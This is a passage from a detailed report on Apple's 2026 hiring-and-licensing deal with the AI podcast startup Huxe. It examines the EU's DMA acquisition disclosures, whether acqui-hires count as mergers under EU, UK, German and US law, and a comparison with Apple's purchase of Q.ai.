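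MacRumors published its report at 10:44 a.m. Brussels time on October 9. If the Commission kept to its four-month minimum, the entry had been online for less than eleven hours. Sixteen minutes later, the Hungarian Apple site iTouch.hu published *Apple új AI podcast partnerrel, a Huxe-szal szövetkezik* (2026), which called the deal a strategic partnership. The site filed the article under rumors, although the information came from an official list.

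Later that day, Rechsteiner and Mendes both linked to the Commission's list, so their readers could check the entry. Two days later, Scott credited MacRumors with the first report.

MacRumors was so quick because it follows the list closely. It reported Apple's deal with SigScalr on the day the Commission published the entry, and it found the Animato entry itself, according to its archive page, *Apple Acquisition*. Specialist reporters watch these disclosures too. MLex, a news service that covers regulation, published *Apple reports acquisition of some staff and assets of AI company Pointable* on the day of that disclosure and counted the deal as Apple's sixth AI-related acquisition since December 2023.

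All the articles about Huxe take the terms of the deal from the same short entry, so half a dozen sites reporting a non-exclusive license is no stronger evidence than the entry alone. The entry is still good evidence, because Apple was legally required to supply the information and could be fined if it was misleading.

### What happened on June 9

The articles disagree about what happened on June 9. Rechsteiner, Scott and iTouch.hu wrote that Apple informed the Commission of the deal that day, while Bergmann wrote that Apple concluded the agreement then.

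The evidence favors the date of the notice. In its 2026 annual report, the European Commission writes that it publishes the summaries "along with the notification date and the identity of undertakings", but doesn't mention the date of the agreement.

The publication date supports the same conclusion. If Apple and Huxe had signed on June 9 and Apple had sent its notice a week later, the four months would have ended on October 16, and the Commission would have published the entry a week earlier than its own rule allows.

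Bergmann could still be right by coincidence, if the companies signed the deal on the day Apple sent the notice. The two dates are easy to confuse. In October 2026, MacRumors cited a newly published Commission notice when it reported that Apple had acquired the audio-editing app Samplab "in June". June was probably when Apple told the Commission about the deal.

The meaning of the June 9 date affects the order of events at Huxe. If the parties concluded their agreement that day, the app had already closed and Huxe's date for deleting its users' data had passed. If June 9 is only the date of the notice, the agreement could be older, because gatekeepers report deals after concluding them. A gap of twenty days would put the agreement before Huxe announced its closure. The founders would then have shut down the app when they already had a deal, while the company still had its users' emails and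 calendars.

Gaps can be much longer than that. Microsoft made its deal with Inflection in March 2024 but didn't report it under Article 14 until October 17, according to the Commission's 2025 annual report. That case was unusual because Microsoft probably hadn't thought it needed to report the deal, and reported it about a month after the Commission had publicly described it as a concentration. Apple had already reported several hiring deals by June 2026, so it had less reason to hesitate over Huxe. A gap of days or a few weeks seems likely, but nothing published rules out a longer one.

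If Apple followed Article 14, it sent the notice before carrying out the deal, so any Huxe employees who moved under the deal did so on or after June 9.

### Why publication took four months

MacRumors' *EU Reveals Apple Made a Tiny Acquisition Last Year* (2026), an article about Apple's deal with invrs.io, reports that the Commission published the information after "a four-month waiting period". The wait applies only to publication, not to permission for the deal.

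Article 14 requires only a yearly list. The four-month wait comes from the European Commission, whose *Questions and answers* describes a rolling publication in which each summary appears at least four months after the notice arrives. The Commission doesn't explain there why it chose four months. One plausible reason is that companies want time to complete a deal before competitors, customers and staff read about it.

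Four months is a minimum, but the dates of five Apple deals suggest that the Commission usually doesn't take much longer. One of the five was for Play, which was an app for designing other apps.

| Deal | Apple's notice | Publication or first report |
|---|---|---|
| invrs.io | October 2025 | Week of February 25, 2026 |
| Animato | January 2026 | May 19, 2026 |
| Play | February 2026 | June 29, 2026 |
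| SigScalr | March 2026 | July 13, 2026 |
| Huxe | June 9, 2026 | October 9, 2026 |

All five fit the rule, but some are stronger evidence for it than others, because only the month of the notice is known for four of them. SigScalr's entry fits only if Apple's notice arrived by March 13. Play's entry is stronger evidence, because even a notice sent on the last day of February would have been four months old by June 29. Huxe is the only deal with exact dates for both the notice and the database entry, and they are exactly four months apart.

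All five took less than five months. The Commission seems to publish Apple's entries soon after the minimum has passed, sometimes on the first possible day. A reporter who knew a notice's date could roughly predict when its summary would appear, but that date only becomes public with the summary.

Rolling publication is also faster than Article 14 requires. If the Commission had published a single list at the end of the year, the Huxe deal would not have appeared until about December. Instead, it publishes acquisitions throughout the year, and together these make up that year's list. A deal can therefore be notified in one year and appear on another year's list, as happened with invrs.io.

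### How many deals gatekeepers report

In its 2026 annual report, the Commission gives the number of notices it has received from all gatekeepers together.

| Year | Notices |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 |
| 2024 | 16 |
| 2025 | 36 |
| Total | 55 |

The figure for 2023 is low partly because the Commission designated the first gatekeepers only in September of that year. The Commission first reported 15 notices for 2024 and later corrected the number to 16. It has not yet given a total for 2026, the year of the Huxe notice.

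Notices more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. The Commission does not break the numbers down by company, but it noted that AI deals were common in 2025 and that several notices were about acquiring talent. Its examples include Google's deal with Upollo and Amazon's with Pixwise.

Part of the increase may come from more cautious reporting instead of more deals. When the Commission made its view of the Inflection deal public in September 2024, gatekeepers learned that hiring a team and licensing its technology could count as a concentration. Companies that had treated such deals as ordinary contracts then had reason to report them. The published totals can't show how much this contributed.

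### What the list is good for

Before the DMA, Apple's small deals usually became public through leaks, if at all. According to MacRumors' archive, Apple bought the Israeli photography startup Camerai about a year and a half before the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported the purchase in August 2020. The Huxe deal became public after only four months, through an EU list that doesn't depend on anyone talking to a reporter.

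Readers can also use the entries to check press reports about them. In August 2026, MacRumors wrote that Apple had agreed to acquire "certain assets" of PlasmaSolve, a materials science company, but the entry quoted in the same article describes a purchase of all the company's shares. Anyone who doubted the headlines about Apple buying Huxe's app could check them the same way.

Before the Commission had named any gatekeepers, Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission's Template Relating to the Obligation to Inform about Gatekeeper Concentrations in the DMA* argued that Article 14 could capture mergers that would otherwise go unseen. The paper went too far in calling this a "screening" of every concentration, because Article 14 gives the Commission information but no power to stop a deal.

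The delay affects only the public, so it is less harmful than it first appears. The Commission has the full notice from the start, and Article 14 sets no four-month wait for passing it to national authorities. But people outside government can't contribute while a deal is in progress. A competitor who thought Apple was taking over an important team, or a Huxe user worried about old emails, would have learned of the deal only in October, when Apple could already have finished hiring.

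The short summaries are a bigger problem, because later reports don't add the missing details. Article 14 requires a follow-up only when a deal creates another very large platform, so Apple never has to report how many Huxe employees accepted its offers. An entry could look exactly the same whether a whole team accepted or everybody declined.

The list also covers only gatekeepers. At the end of 2025 there were seven: Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Nvidia was not one of them, so its reported $20 billion deal with Groq that December did not require an Article 14 notice. Apple, however, had to report hiring the only employee of invrs.io. Spotify was not a gatekeeper either. If it had made Huxe the same offer that Apple did, the Commission would have had nothing to publish, although Spotify is European and competes with Huxe much more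 directly.

Finally, the list includes only deals that gatekeepers decide to report. If Apple had recruited Huxe's engineers one by one, without any agreement with the company, it would probably have had nothing to report. The count of 55 notices is therefore a minimum for how often gatekeepers absorb startup teams and technology, and the list doesn't show how many other cases there were.

### Would American law have made the deal public?

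Apple and Huxe are both American companies, but probably no American rule would have made their deal public.

The Huxe deal was almost certainly too small to require a notice to the American antitrust agencies. Even a larger deal might have stayed secret, because American law makes these notices confidential. The main exception is that the agencies publish the companies' names when they end the waiting period early.

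Securities law requires a listed company to announce an agreement within four business days only if it is material and outside the company's ordinary business. Roughly, an agreement is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Apple has annual revenue of more than $400 billion, so a contract with a startup of Huxe's size is very unlikely to qualify. Huxe had no listed shares, so the requirement did not apply to it.

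Other public records would not have revealed much about the deal. A merger normally involves filing a certificate with the state where the startup is incorporated, and companies that buy patents usually register the change of owner with the patent office. Job offers and a non-exclusive license don't normally lead to either filing.

American regulators have themselves had trouble learning about small deals. In 2020 the FTC ordered Apple and four other large technology companies to hand over information about acquisitions from the previous decade that they hadn't had to report. The resulting 2021 study covered 616 transactions but gave statistics instead of a list that reporters could search.

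Without the DMA, the Huxe deal would most likely have come out through a leak or a former Huxe employee's LinkedIn profile. Either way, the public might have learned that some of the team had moved to Apple without hearing about the license.

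## Does hiring staff and licensing technology avoid merger review?

Hiring a startup's staff and licensing its technology can avoid some merger rules, especially in the United States, but it does not reliably avoid merger review. Competition authorities in Brussels, London and Bonn all considered Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection a merger, although Microsoft did not buy the company. The deal's structure probably made little difference for Huxe, because Apple could probably have bought such a small startup outright without anyone's approval. Nothing published shows that any authority has reviewed the Huxe deal.

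Scott wrote that large companies use this structure to absorb talent and technology "without triggering a full acquisition review". Whether that is true depends on what "review" means. A company may have to report a deal and wait for approval, but an authority may also be able to examine a deal that nobody had to report. Authorities usually approve the deals they examine. The European Commission approved more than 99% of the mergers it reviewed in the past ten years, 95% of them without conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026).

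### When hiring counts as a merger in the EU

EU merger law applies only to concentrations, which under Article 3 of the EU Merger Regulation are mergers between independent companies and acquisitions of control over all or part of another business. The change of control must be lasting, according to the regulation's introduction, included in a European Commission collection of competition rules (2021).

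Control means the possibility of exercising decisive influence over a business, according to the Commission's guidance in the Official Journal of the European Union (2008). It can come from shares, assets, contracts or "any other means", so Apple's decision not to buy shares doesn't rule out control.

A contract gives control only if it lasts a very long time and provides about as much power over the other company's management and resources as a purchase would. The guidance cites one case in which management agreements ran for 10 to 15 years. Apple's license falls far short of this standard, since Huxe's owners and directors can still decide what Huxe does.

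It is harder to say whether Apple took over part of Huxe's business. Under the guidance, assets count as a business only if they have a market presence and their own turnover. A license alone counts only if it is exclusive in at least some territory and transfers the activity that generates turnover. Apple's non-exclusive license therefore could not be a concentration by itself.

Hiring the staff could change that, because the Merger Regulation treats closely connected transactions as a single concentration if each is a condition of the other. If Apple wanted the license only along with the team, an authority could review both together, even if they were in separate contracts.

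Olivier Guersent, who led the European Commission's competition department until 2025, has said that acqui-hires can count as mergers because staff are part of a company's assets. It is odd to speak of lasting control over engineers who can resign soon after joining Apple, but the buyer in an ordinary purchase of a software company also depends on people who can leave.

### How regulators classified Microsoft's deal with Inflection

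The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was the first to take an active interest in the Inflection deal, according to *When does the hiring of another company's staff require merger control approval?*, an article by the law firm Bird & Bird. The test in British law is whether two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* explains that an enterprise is an activity rather than a legal entity, and that it can consist of employees and their know-how if these allow the activity to continue.

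Microsoft had hired almost all of Inflection's team, and the license helped them carry on with the consumer products they had been planning. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had acquired Inflection's ability to develop chatbots and the AI models behind them. It added that hiring a team with relevant know-how could fall within its powers "even without further assets".

The CMA also had to show that the deal was important enough in the UK. It used the share of supply test, which requires the two businesses together to supply at least 25% of some product or service, with the deal adding to the share. By website visits in February 2024, their combined share of chatbots was above 25%, with Inflection contributing no more than five percentage points. The CMA counted ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's share because it believed Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy. Without ChatGPT, the combined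 share would probably have been below 25%. Apple had no comparable position in personalized podcasts.

The CMA then cleared the deal. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of visits and had failed to build a lasting audience. Competitors didn't see Pi's main selling point, its emotional intelligence, as much of a threat, and they could easily have copied many of the features Inflection was developing.

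The European Commission (2024) also called the deal a concentration in a statement on September 18, 2024. It found that Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in the markets for chatbots and AI models, and noted that Inflection had announced a move into a different business the same day Microsoft announced the hiring. But the Commission never decided whether the deal harmed competition, because it lost the power to review the deal.

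The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's cartel office, called Microsoft's deal with Inflection a "de facto takeover" in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024). It had examined Microsoft's contracts with both Inflection and its shareholders. Germany can review deals worth more than €400 million even if the startup has little revenue, as long as the startup has substantial operations there. The deal was large enough, but Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few German users, so the office ended its proceedings.

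| Authority | Was it a merger? | Could it review the deal? | How the case ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA | Yes | Yes | Cleared |
| European Commission | Yes | No, after a court judgment | No decision |
| Bundeskartellamt | Yes | No, too few German users | Proceedings ended |

These cases are good evidence that regulators look past the form of a deal, but weaker evidence of what courts would accept. The Commission gave its view in a press statement, not a formal decision that Microsoft could have appealed, and Microsoft had little reason to challenge the CMA's reasoning after the CMA cleared the deal. The transfer was also unusually complete, since nearly the whole team moved. A deal for three engineers out of thirty would be much harder to call a merger.

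### Thresholds, Article 22 and the Illumina judgment

Companies have to report a concentration to the European Commission only if their turnover is high enough. The main test requires a combined worldwide turnover of more than €5 billion, and at least two of the companies must each have more than €250 million in the EU. An alternative test has lower figures but still requires at least two companies to have more than €100 million each in the EU. Apple therefore can't meet either test alone. If the buyer takes only part of a company, only that part's turnover counts on the seller's side.

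Turnover is a poor measure of a startup's importance, since a company can be worth billions before it sells much. Article 22 of the Merger Regulation lets an EU country ask the Commission to review a deal that falls below the turnover thresholds, if the deal affects trade between EU countries and threatens to significantly affect competition in the country that asks.

From 2021 the European Commission encouraged EU countries to refer deals to it that they couldn't review under their own laws. It used this approach against Illumina's purchase of Grail. Illumina is an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, and Grail was a developer of cancer blood tests with no revenue in the EU. On September 3, 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country can't refer a deal to the Commission that it has no power to review under its own merger law.

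The judgment came 16 days before the Commission's September 19 deadline for deciding whether to accept seven countries' requests that it take the Inflection case. The countries had made the requests at the Commission's invitation, and all seven withdrew them.

Microsoft therefore escaped EU review because of Inflection's low turnover and a judgment about a different company. The form of the deal did not matter, since Microsoft would have escaped review for the same reasons if it had bought every share in Inflection.

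### Small deals that national authorities can still examine

The Illumina judgment made national merger laws more important, because a country that can review a small deal itself can still refer it to the Commission. Authorities in some countries have "call-in" powers to demand notification of deals below the usual thresholds. Slaughter and May's *Competition Law in the Digital Age* (2026), a newsletter from a group of European law firms, lists Denmark, Italy and Ireland as examples and says a French proposal was expected during 2026.

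Within weeks of the judgment, Italy called in Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli startup whose software manages AI chips, and referred it to the Commission. The Commission cleared the deal in December 2024. Nvidia challenged the referral in court.

The Dutch competition authority, the ACM, wants a similar power. In its announcement about the Inflection referrals, it argued that small acquisitions can also harm consumers, for example when a dominant company buys a rising competitor.

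Germany may also extend its rules. An article on the legal site LexBlog describes a proposal to count a startup's "possible or future" activities in Germany as well as its current ones. That might have helped the Bundeskartellamt in the Inflection case, because Inflection could have gained more German users later.

Authorities can also challenge a small deal after it closes if the buyer was already dominant, as the Court of Justice confirmed in its 2023 Towercast judgment. In November 2025 the French authority applied that judgment to Doctolib, a medical booking service that had bought its main competitor, MonDocteur, for about €38 million in 2018. According to Slaughter and May, the authority relied heavily on internal documents about "killing" the competing product. The fine for the acquisition was only €50,000 because the law had been unclear at the time, but the authority warned that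 later offenders could pay more. Doctolib has appealed.

None of this poses much risk to the Huxe deal. Italy's power covers buyers of Apple's size, but its competition authority must also find a real risk to competition in Italy. Under Towercast, the buyer must gain so much dominance that its only remaining competitors are ones whose behavior depends on it. Google, Spotify and Amazon all offer something similar to Huxe, and none of them depends on Apple in that way.

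A country would probably also be too late to refer the Huxe deal under Article 22. The deadline is 15 working days after the country learns enough about a deal to assess it. The Commission has to share Article 14 notices with national authorities, so that period may have ended months before the press found the entry in October.

### Was the Huxe deal a concentration?

The published facts about Huxe are too thin for a firm answer, but they make a weaker case than Inflection's did.

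| What regulators considered | Inflection | Huxe |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Microsoft hired nearly everyone | Apple could make offers to "certain" employees, and nobody has published how many accepted |
| License | Non-exclusive | Non-exclusive |
| Product | Pi was available when Microsoft announced the deal | The app closed on May 28, before Apple's notice |
| Startup's later business | A different activity | None reported |

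Huxe isn't outside merger law just because its app is free. The Commission's 2008 guidance refers to turnover, but the Commission still treated Inflection as having a market position that Microsoft could take over, even though Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was also free to consumers.

The closure of the app is more important because Huxe had no users and offered no service by June 9, so it is hard to see what market position it could have passed to Apple. If the companies made their agreement after May 28, Apple probably acquired staff and technology licenses rather than a business.

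But the agreement may be older than June 9, which is probably the date of Apple's notice. If Apple and Huxe agreed on the deal while the app was still running, a regulator could treat the closure as part of it, because the team would have left a live product to join Apple and the product would have disappeared as a result. If regulators couldn't do this, any startup could avoid merger law by shutting down its app a week before signing. Bird & Bird asks nearly the same question in its article, which considers whether authorities can act if a company hires away another's most valuable asset and the other company then leaves the market.

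The number of people who moved is just as important. If Apple hired the founders and most of the engineers, it could perhaps rebuild the Huxe app in a few months, and the deal would look like a small version of Inflection's. If it hired two people to work on Siri, there would be little reason to call the deal a concentration. Based on public information, it probably was not a concentration, mainly because the app was gone. Evidence that most of the team joined Apple under an agreement made before the closure could reverse that conclusion.

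### Did Apple's notice concede the point?

Article 14 of the DMA requires gatekeepers to report intended concentrations, as defined in the Merger Regulation. One reading of Apple's notice is therefore that Apple accepted that the Huxe deal was a concentration. Apple would have had no duty to report an ordinary license and a few job offers, and its experienced competition lawyers presumably knew that.

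Apple may instead have been acting cautiously, since an unnecessary notice costs far less than the fine for failing to file a required one. It could sensibly report a deal even if it believed the deal was probably not a concentration.

Apple's other notices fit this second reading better. Besides the WhyLabs and TrueMeeting deals that Boyce covered, Apple reported one with Pointable for "certain assets" and "certain North American-based employees", according to the notice that MLex quoted. It seems more likely that Apple's lawyers report any deal for a startup's staff or technology that could plausibly qualify than that they decided each time that the company had taken over a business with a market presence.

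The European Commission doesn't treat these notices as admissions either. It writes in its 2026 annual report on the DMA that whether deals to acquire talent are concentrations "requires a case-by-case analysis", so a notice alone doesn't settle the question.

Whether a deal is a concentration under Article 3 depends on what changed hands, not on whether Apple reported it as one. An authority or court would have to apply the definition to the facts.

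### What changed in the EU in 2026

On December 7, 2026, the Commission adopted new merger guidelines, according to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026). They replace guidelines from 2004 and 2008 and apply to mergers notified after January 1, 2027. They are the first to include guidance on "killer acquisitions", in which a buyer may want to shut down a product that a competitor is developing.

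The guidelines also create an "innovation shield" for harmless deals involving startups and research projects. Gatekeepers may not benefit from it. The draft published earlier in the year excluded companies designated under the DMA from the shield, according to the law firm Skadden's analysis, *EC’s Draft Merger Guidelines Open New Arguments for Merger Parties* (2026).

The draft also covered harm to workers. Debevoise's *EU Publishes New Draft Merger Guidelines* (2026), from another law firm, explains that a merger could lower wages or worsen working conditions, especially in industries where workers have few other employers. In theory this concern fits acqui-hires, since the buyer wants the staff. But AI engineers have been changing employers for very large pay packages, so it would be hard to show that Apple's hiring of a small team lowered anyone's wages.

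The guidelines cover how the Commission judges a deal once it has the power to review it. They don't change the turnover thresholds or the definition of a concentration in the Merger Regulation, so they would not bring a deal like Huxe's before the Commission.

The Commission was also reviewing the DMA in 2026. Slaughter and May's summary of the early feedback lists requests to cover more kinds of platforms, change how the Commission designates gatekeepers and strengthen enforcement. It mentions no proposal about hiring deals.

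### Reporting and review in the United States

The form of a deal makes more difference in the United States. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to report large acquisitions of shares or assets and wait, usually 30 days, before completing them. In 2026 the requirement applies only to acquisitions worth more than $133.9 million.

Above that figure, whether a deal must be reported can also depend on the size of the companies. When the target isn't a manufacturer, a deal worth up to $535.5 million generally has to be reported only if the target has at least $26.8 million in assets or $267.8 million in yearly sales. Unless Huxe had far more money than its announced funding, Apple could probably have bought the whole company for several hundred million dollars without having to report the purchase.

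A non-exclusive license does not normally count as an acquisition under these rules, although an exclusive one can. Job offers don't count, since a startup's employees are not its property. A company can therefore spend billions on a hiring and licensing deal without filing a report, even when buying the same startup's shares would have required one. The $650 million Microsoft paid in the Inflection deal would have been well above the threshold if it had been a purchase price.

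Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rules limit the exemption by letting the agency disregard a transaction or device that companies use to avoid a filing, and apply the law to the substance of the deal. The FTC would have to show that avoidance was the purpose, which is difficult when the companies can point to other reasons, such as speed or wanting to choose particular employees.

The authorities can sue over a deal even when the companies do not have to report it. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition, whatever their size. Bazaarvoice, which sold software for online product reviews, bought its main competitor, PowerReviews, in a deal the companies did not have to report. The Justice Department sued over the completed purchase in 2013 and won the following year.

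To challenge a reverse acqui-hire under merger law, the government would first have to persuade a court that hiring people and taking a non-exclusive license amounts to acquiring "assets". American courts don't seem to have decided whether it does. The government could instead use the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade and doesn't require an acquisition, but proving a violation is usually harder.

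The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2024 that the FTC was investigating whether Microsoft had structured its Inflection deal to avoid merger review. In January 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson told Bloomberg that the agency would look at acqui-hires to see whether companies were using them to avoid review. His statement did not change the filing requirements.

Recent American merger enforcement has been fairly favorable to buyers. The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes enforcement in 2025 as tough on the conduct of large technology companies but "more pragmatic" about their deals, particularly in AI. An agency taking that approach would be more likely to spend time on Nvidia's deal with Groq than on Apple's deal with Huxe, whose podcast app has closed.

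### What the form could change for Huxe

The available evidence suggests that even an outright purchase of Huxe would have fallen below the thresholds for merger review. Huxe's revenue and the price of the deal are unknown, so nobody outside the companies can check every threshold. The table shows the main tests that an outright purchase would have faced.

| Where | Main tests for an outright purchase | Would Huxe have met them? |
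|---|---|---|
| EU | At least two companies with more than €250 million each in EU turnover, or €100 million under the alternative test | Almost certainly not, with a free app |
| Germany | A price above €400 million and substantial German operations, if turnover is low | Very unlikely |
| UK | Since 2025, UK turnover above £100 million, a 25% combined share of supply, or a very large buyer and a target with a UK link | Perhaps, if the app had enough of a UK link |
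| United States | A price above $133.9 million, with further size tests up to $535.5 million | Very unlikely |

The UK is the only jurisdiction where the answer is uncertain. Under a test that took effect in January 2025, the CMA can review a deal if one company has at least a 33% share of some product or service and more than £350 million in UK turnover. The other company needs only a link to the UK, such as supplying customers there, and the two don't have to compete. Apple is large enough to meet the first condition. Huxe might have met the second while its app was running, if it served British users, but the argument that it did became much weaker once the app closed.

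The CMA generally has four months to act after a deal closes or its main facts become public, whichever is later. If the facts of the Huxe deal first became public on October 9, that period could run until February 2027. British companies don't have to report mergers in advance. But the CMA would have little reason to pursue a deal for an app that has shut down, since it cleared Microsoft's hiring of nearly all of Inflection's team.

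A regulator would have had little reason to block even an outright purchase. Huxe had no known market power, and several much larger companies were building similar products. The actual deal is even less of a concern because the license is non-exclusive, so Huxe can offer the same technology to Apple's competitors. A regulator worried that Apple had removed a promising independent team would have to show that the team was likely to become an important competitor, but Huxe had stopped developing its only known product.

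Scott's explanation therefore fits the billion-dollar AI deals better than this one. Under Article 14, Apple would also have had to tell the Commission if it had bought Huxe outright. That duty would have been less open to doubt, because buying a whole company is a much clearer change of control than offering jobs to some of its staff.

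## How does the deal compare with Apple's purchase of Q.ai?

Apple bought all of Q.ai, an Israeli startup, reportedly for close to $2 billion. Its deal with Huxe gave it only a license and the right to offer jobs to some employees, for an unknown price. Both startups worked on AI and audio, and both deals became public in 2026.

### What Apple bought

Apple confirmed the Q.ai purchase to Reuters on January 29, 2026. Johny Srouji, Apple's chip chief, called Q.ai "a remarkable company" in a statement, according to MacRumors' *Apple Made Its Second-Biggest Acquisition Ever This Year* (2026). Apple did not give a price, but unnamed sources told the *Financial Times* it was close to $2 billion.

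Other estimates were lower. CTech, the English-language site of the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, gave a range of $1 billion to $2 billion in *Why Apple paid billions for a company with no revenue* and $1.5 billion to $2 billion in *What made Q.ai worth $1.5 billion to Apple*. Apple paid $3 billion for the headphone maker Beats in 2014 and $1 billion for Intel's smartphone modem business in 2019, so any price between those two makes Q.ai its second-largest known purchase.

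Neither company has published the contract, but the price, the payout to investors and the expected move of the whole staff all fit a purchase of the entire company.

Aviad Maizels, Yonatan Wexler and Avi Barliya founded Q.ai, which had no revenue and had never formally announced its existence. Its technology uses optical sensors to detect tiny movements of the facial muscles, skin and jaw, and can work out from them what someone is saying even if they whisper or only mouth the words. It can also pick out a person's voice in places too noisy for ordinary microphones. iClarified's *Apple Acquires Israeli AI Startup Q.AI for Nearly $2 Billion* (2026) adds that Q.ai designed the technology for headphones or smart glasses, whose wearer could silently give commands to an AI assistant.

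Some of Q.ai's patent filings describe detecting that a person intends to speak before they say anything. The filings show what the inventors wanted to protect but not how well it works, and Q.ai never explained its work publicly.

Apple had already bought one company that Maizels co-founded, the 3D-sensing firm PrimeSense, for several hundred million dollars in 2013. PrimeSense's technology became the basis of Face ID, the iPhone's face-recognition system. That history may have made Apple more willing to pay a very large sum for Q.ai, which had no product on the market.

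At the time of the sale, CTech expected roughly 100 Q.ai employees to join Apple's hardware division under Srouji. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, gave the same number and said the founding team would move too. Apple has not published how many people joined or stayed.

### The two deals side by side

| | Q.ai | Huxe |
|---|---|---|
| What Apple obtained | The company, with its technology and staff | The right to offer jobs to certain employees, and a non-exclusive license |
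| Who owns the startup | Apple | Its own shareholders |
| Price | Close to $2 billion, with other estimates from $1 billion | Unknown |
| Source of the price | Unnamed sources of the *Financial Times*, and estimates in CTech | None |
| Who made the deal public | Apple, in a confirmation to Reuters | The European Commission, on its acquisitions list |
| Time from agreement to publicity | Unknown | Unknown, but at least four months |
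| Number of staff moving | About 100 expected | Unknown |
| Named staff | The founders, Maizels, Wexler and Barliya | Unknown |
| Money raised earlier | About $100 million, by CTech's estimate | $4.6 million |

We don't know how long the Q.ai deal stayed private because nobody has published the signing date. CTech dates the purchase to the Thursday Apple confirmed it, but the companies could have signed earlier.

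Owning the technology probably mattered more to Apple in Q.ai's case than in Huxe's. Q.ai had filed patents on an unusual way of recognizing speech, and a nonexclusive license would have let it license that technology to Apple's competitors too. Google already had ties to Q.ai, whose investors included GV, the investment arm of Google's parent company, and Gradient Ventures, Google's own AI fund. Huxe's main features resembled products that Google, Spotify and Amazon already offered, so Apple had less to gain from exclusive rights to Huxe's technology.

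Q.ai was also probably in a stronger position than Huxe to demand a high price. It had recently explored raising more money, which suggests that its owners could have turned Apple down and carried on. Huxe may have had other offers, but it had closed its app before Apple told the Commission about the deal.

### Why there is no price ratio

The $4.6 million figure for Huxe is what investors put into the company, not what Apple paid, so comparing it with Q.ai's $2 billion price doesn't show how much more Apple paid for Q.ai.

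The amount a startup has raised is a poor guide to what a larger company will pay. If Q.ai raised $100 million and sold for $2 billion, the price was 20 times the money raised. Microsoft's $650 million deal with Inflection came to about 43% of the money Inflection had raised. Applying those ratios to the $4.6 million Huxe raised gives a price between about $2 million and $92 million, and the real price could be outside that range.

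Apple's 2025 deal with Prompt AI, a computer-vision startup, is a closer precedent than the Q.ai purchase and suggests a low price for the Huxe deal. According to iClarified, CNBC reported that Prompt's investors would get some money back but "won't be made whole". However, this is only one case, and Huxe's founders were better known.

Price per employee would be a somewhat fairer comparison when the buyer mainly wants the team. Q.ai had about 100 employees, so its price works out to as much as $20 million each. The same figure can't be calculated for Huxe because neither the price nor the number of people who moved is public.

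Even if Huxe's license fee were public, it would not be directly comparable to the price of Q.ai. Apple paid Q.ai's shareholders for the whole company, while a license fee would cover much less and would exclude anything Apple paid the new employees directly.

CTech's estimate that Q.ai's investors made about ten times their money requires the same care. For it to be true, they would have had to own the entire company if the price was $1 billion, or half of it if the price was $2 billion.

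Q.ai raised roughly 22 times as much money as Huxe, if CTech's estimate is right, but this reflects the size of the two startups more than the deals.

### How the press compared them

Bergmann writes on Apfelpage that Apple has been buying expertise for months, sometimes for billions and sometimes quietly. The article mentions Q.ai, at about $2 billion, and Kuzu, a Canadian database company that quietly changed owners in October 2025. It calls Huxe a "third variety" in which Apple takes the people but not the company.

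Bergmann was right about the form of the Huxe deal, but the three varieties overlap because the first two differ in price and publicity, while the third differs in what Apple acquired. The Huxe deal, for example, was also quiet. The third variety wasn't new either, since Apple had already made deals with WhyLabs and Animato for job offers and a license.

Two days later, Bergmann (2026), in *Datenanalyse*, blurred this distinction by calling Apple's deal with the data-software company Ascend.io a takeover and a "classic acqui-hire". Apple had again made job offers and obtained a license, this time along with some patents, but had not bought the company.

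Rechsteiner's article on Huxe did not mention Q.ai, but MacRumors had mentioned Q.ai in an article about a very small deal as early as February. *Apple's Next Acquisition Revealed* reported that Apple was taking on the only employee of invrs.io. It also mentioned the nearly $2 billion Apple paid for Q.ai and the $3 billion it paid for Beats, but drew no conclusion from the difference.

Mendes wrote on 9to5Mac that the Huxe deal was at least Apple's fourth AI-related deal disclosed in 2026. The word "fourth" links to the site's May article on Animato, where Mendes listed similar arrangements with Prompt AI, WhyLabs, Mayday Labs and TrueMeeting. That list doesn't explain the count, because the WhyLabs and TrueMeeting deals became public in 2025.

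The count is still correct. Q.ai, invrs.io, Animato and Huxe make four, and Kuzu would be a fifth if a graph database (one that stores connections between pieces of data) counts as AI. Bergmann repeated the count but attributed it to entries on the Commission's list. The Q.ai purchase became public because Apple confirmed it, so Q.ai belongs in Bergmann's version only if it also has an entry on the list. Two more AI companies, Samplab and Ascend.io, followed later in October, bringing the total to at least six.

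### The legal forms of Apple's other deals

Sorting Apple's deals by what it acquired makes Huxe look much less unusual than a comparison with Q.ai does.

| What Apple acquired | Deals |
|---|---|
| The whole company | PlasmaSolve (with job offers), Q.ai (according to press reports) |
| Selected assets and the right to hire staff | invrs.io, SigScalr, Play, Samplab, Pointable, TrueMeeting |
| A non-exclusive license and the right to hire staff | Huxe, WhyLabs |
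| The same, with patents or patent applications | Animato, Ascend.io |
| Unclear from the published reports | Patchflyer, Kuzu, Prompt AI |

Patchflyer was the one-person company behind Color.io, a tool for adjusting the colors of photographs and film. MacRumors wrote both that Apple bought the company and that it bought Color.io, so the deal could have been a purchase of shares or of assets. The difference is small in practice because the owner, Jonathan Ochmann, was the only employee. MacRumors also wrote that he now works for Apple.

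The form of Apple's deal with Kuzu is uncertain for a similar reason. MacRumors reported that Apple acquired the company, and that Kuzu's website then went offline and its public code repository was archived. Both often happen after a startup makes a deal with Apple, even when Apple has not bought its shares.

Only some of Prompt AI's staff were due to join Apple. This makes it less likely that Apple bought the whole company, but it doesn't show whether Apple bought the technology or licensed it.

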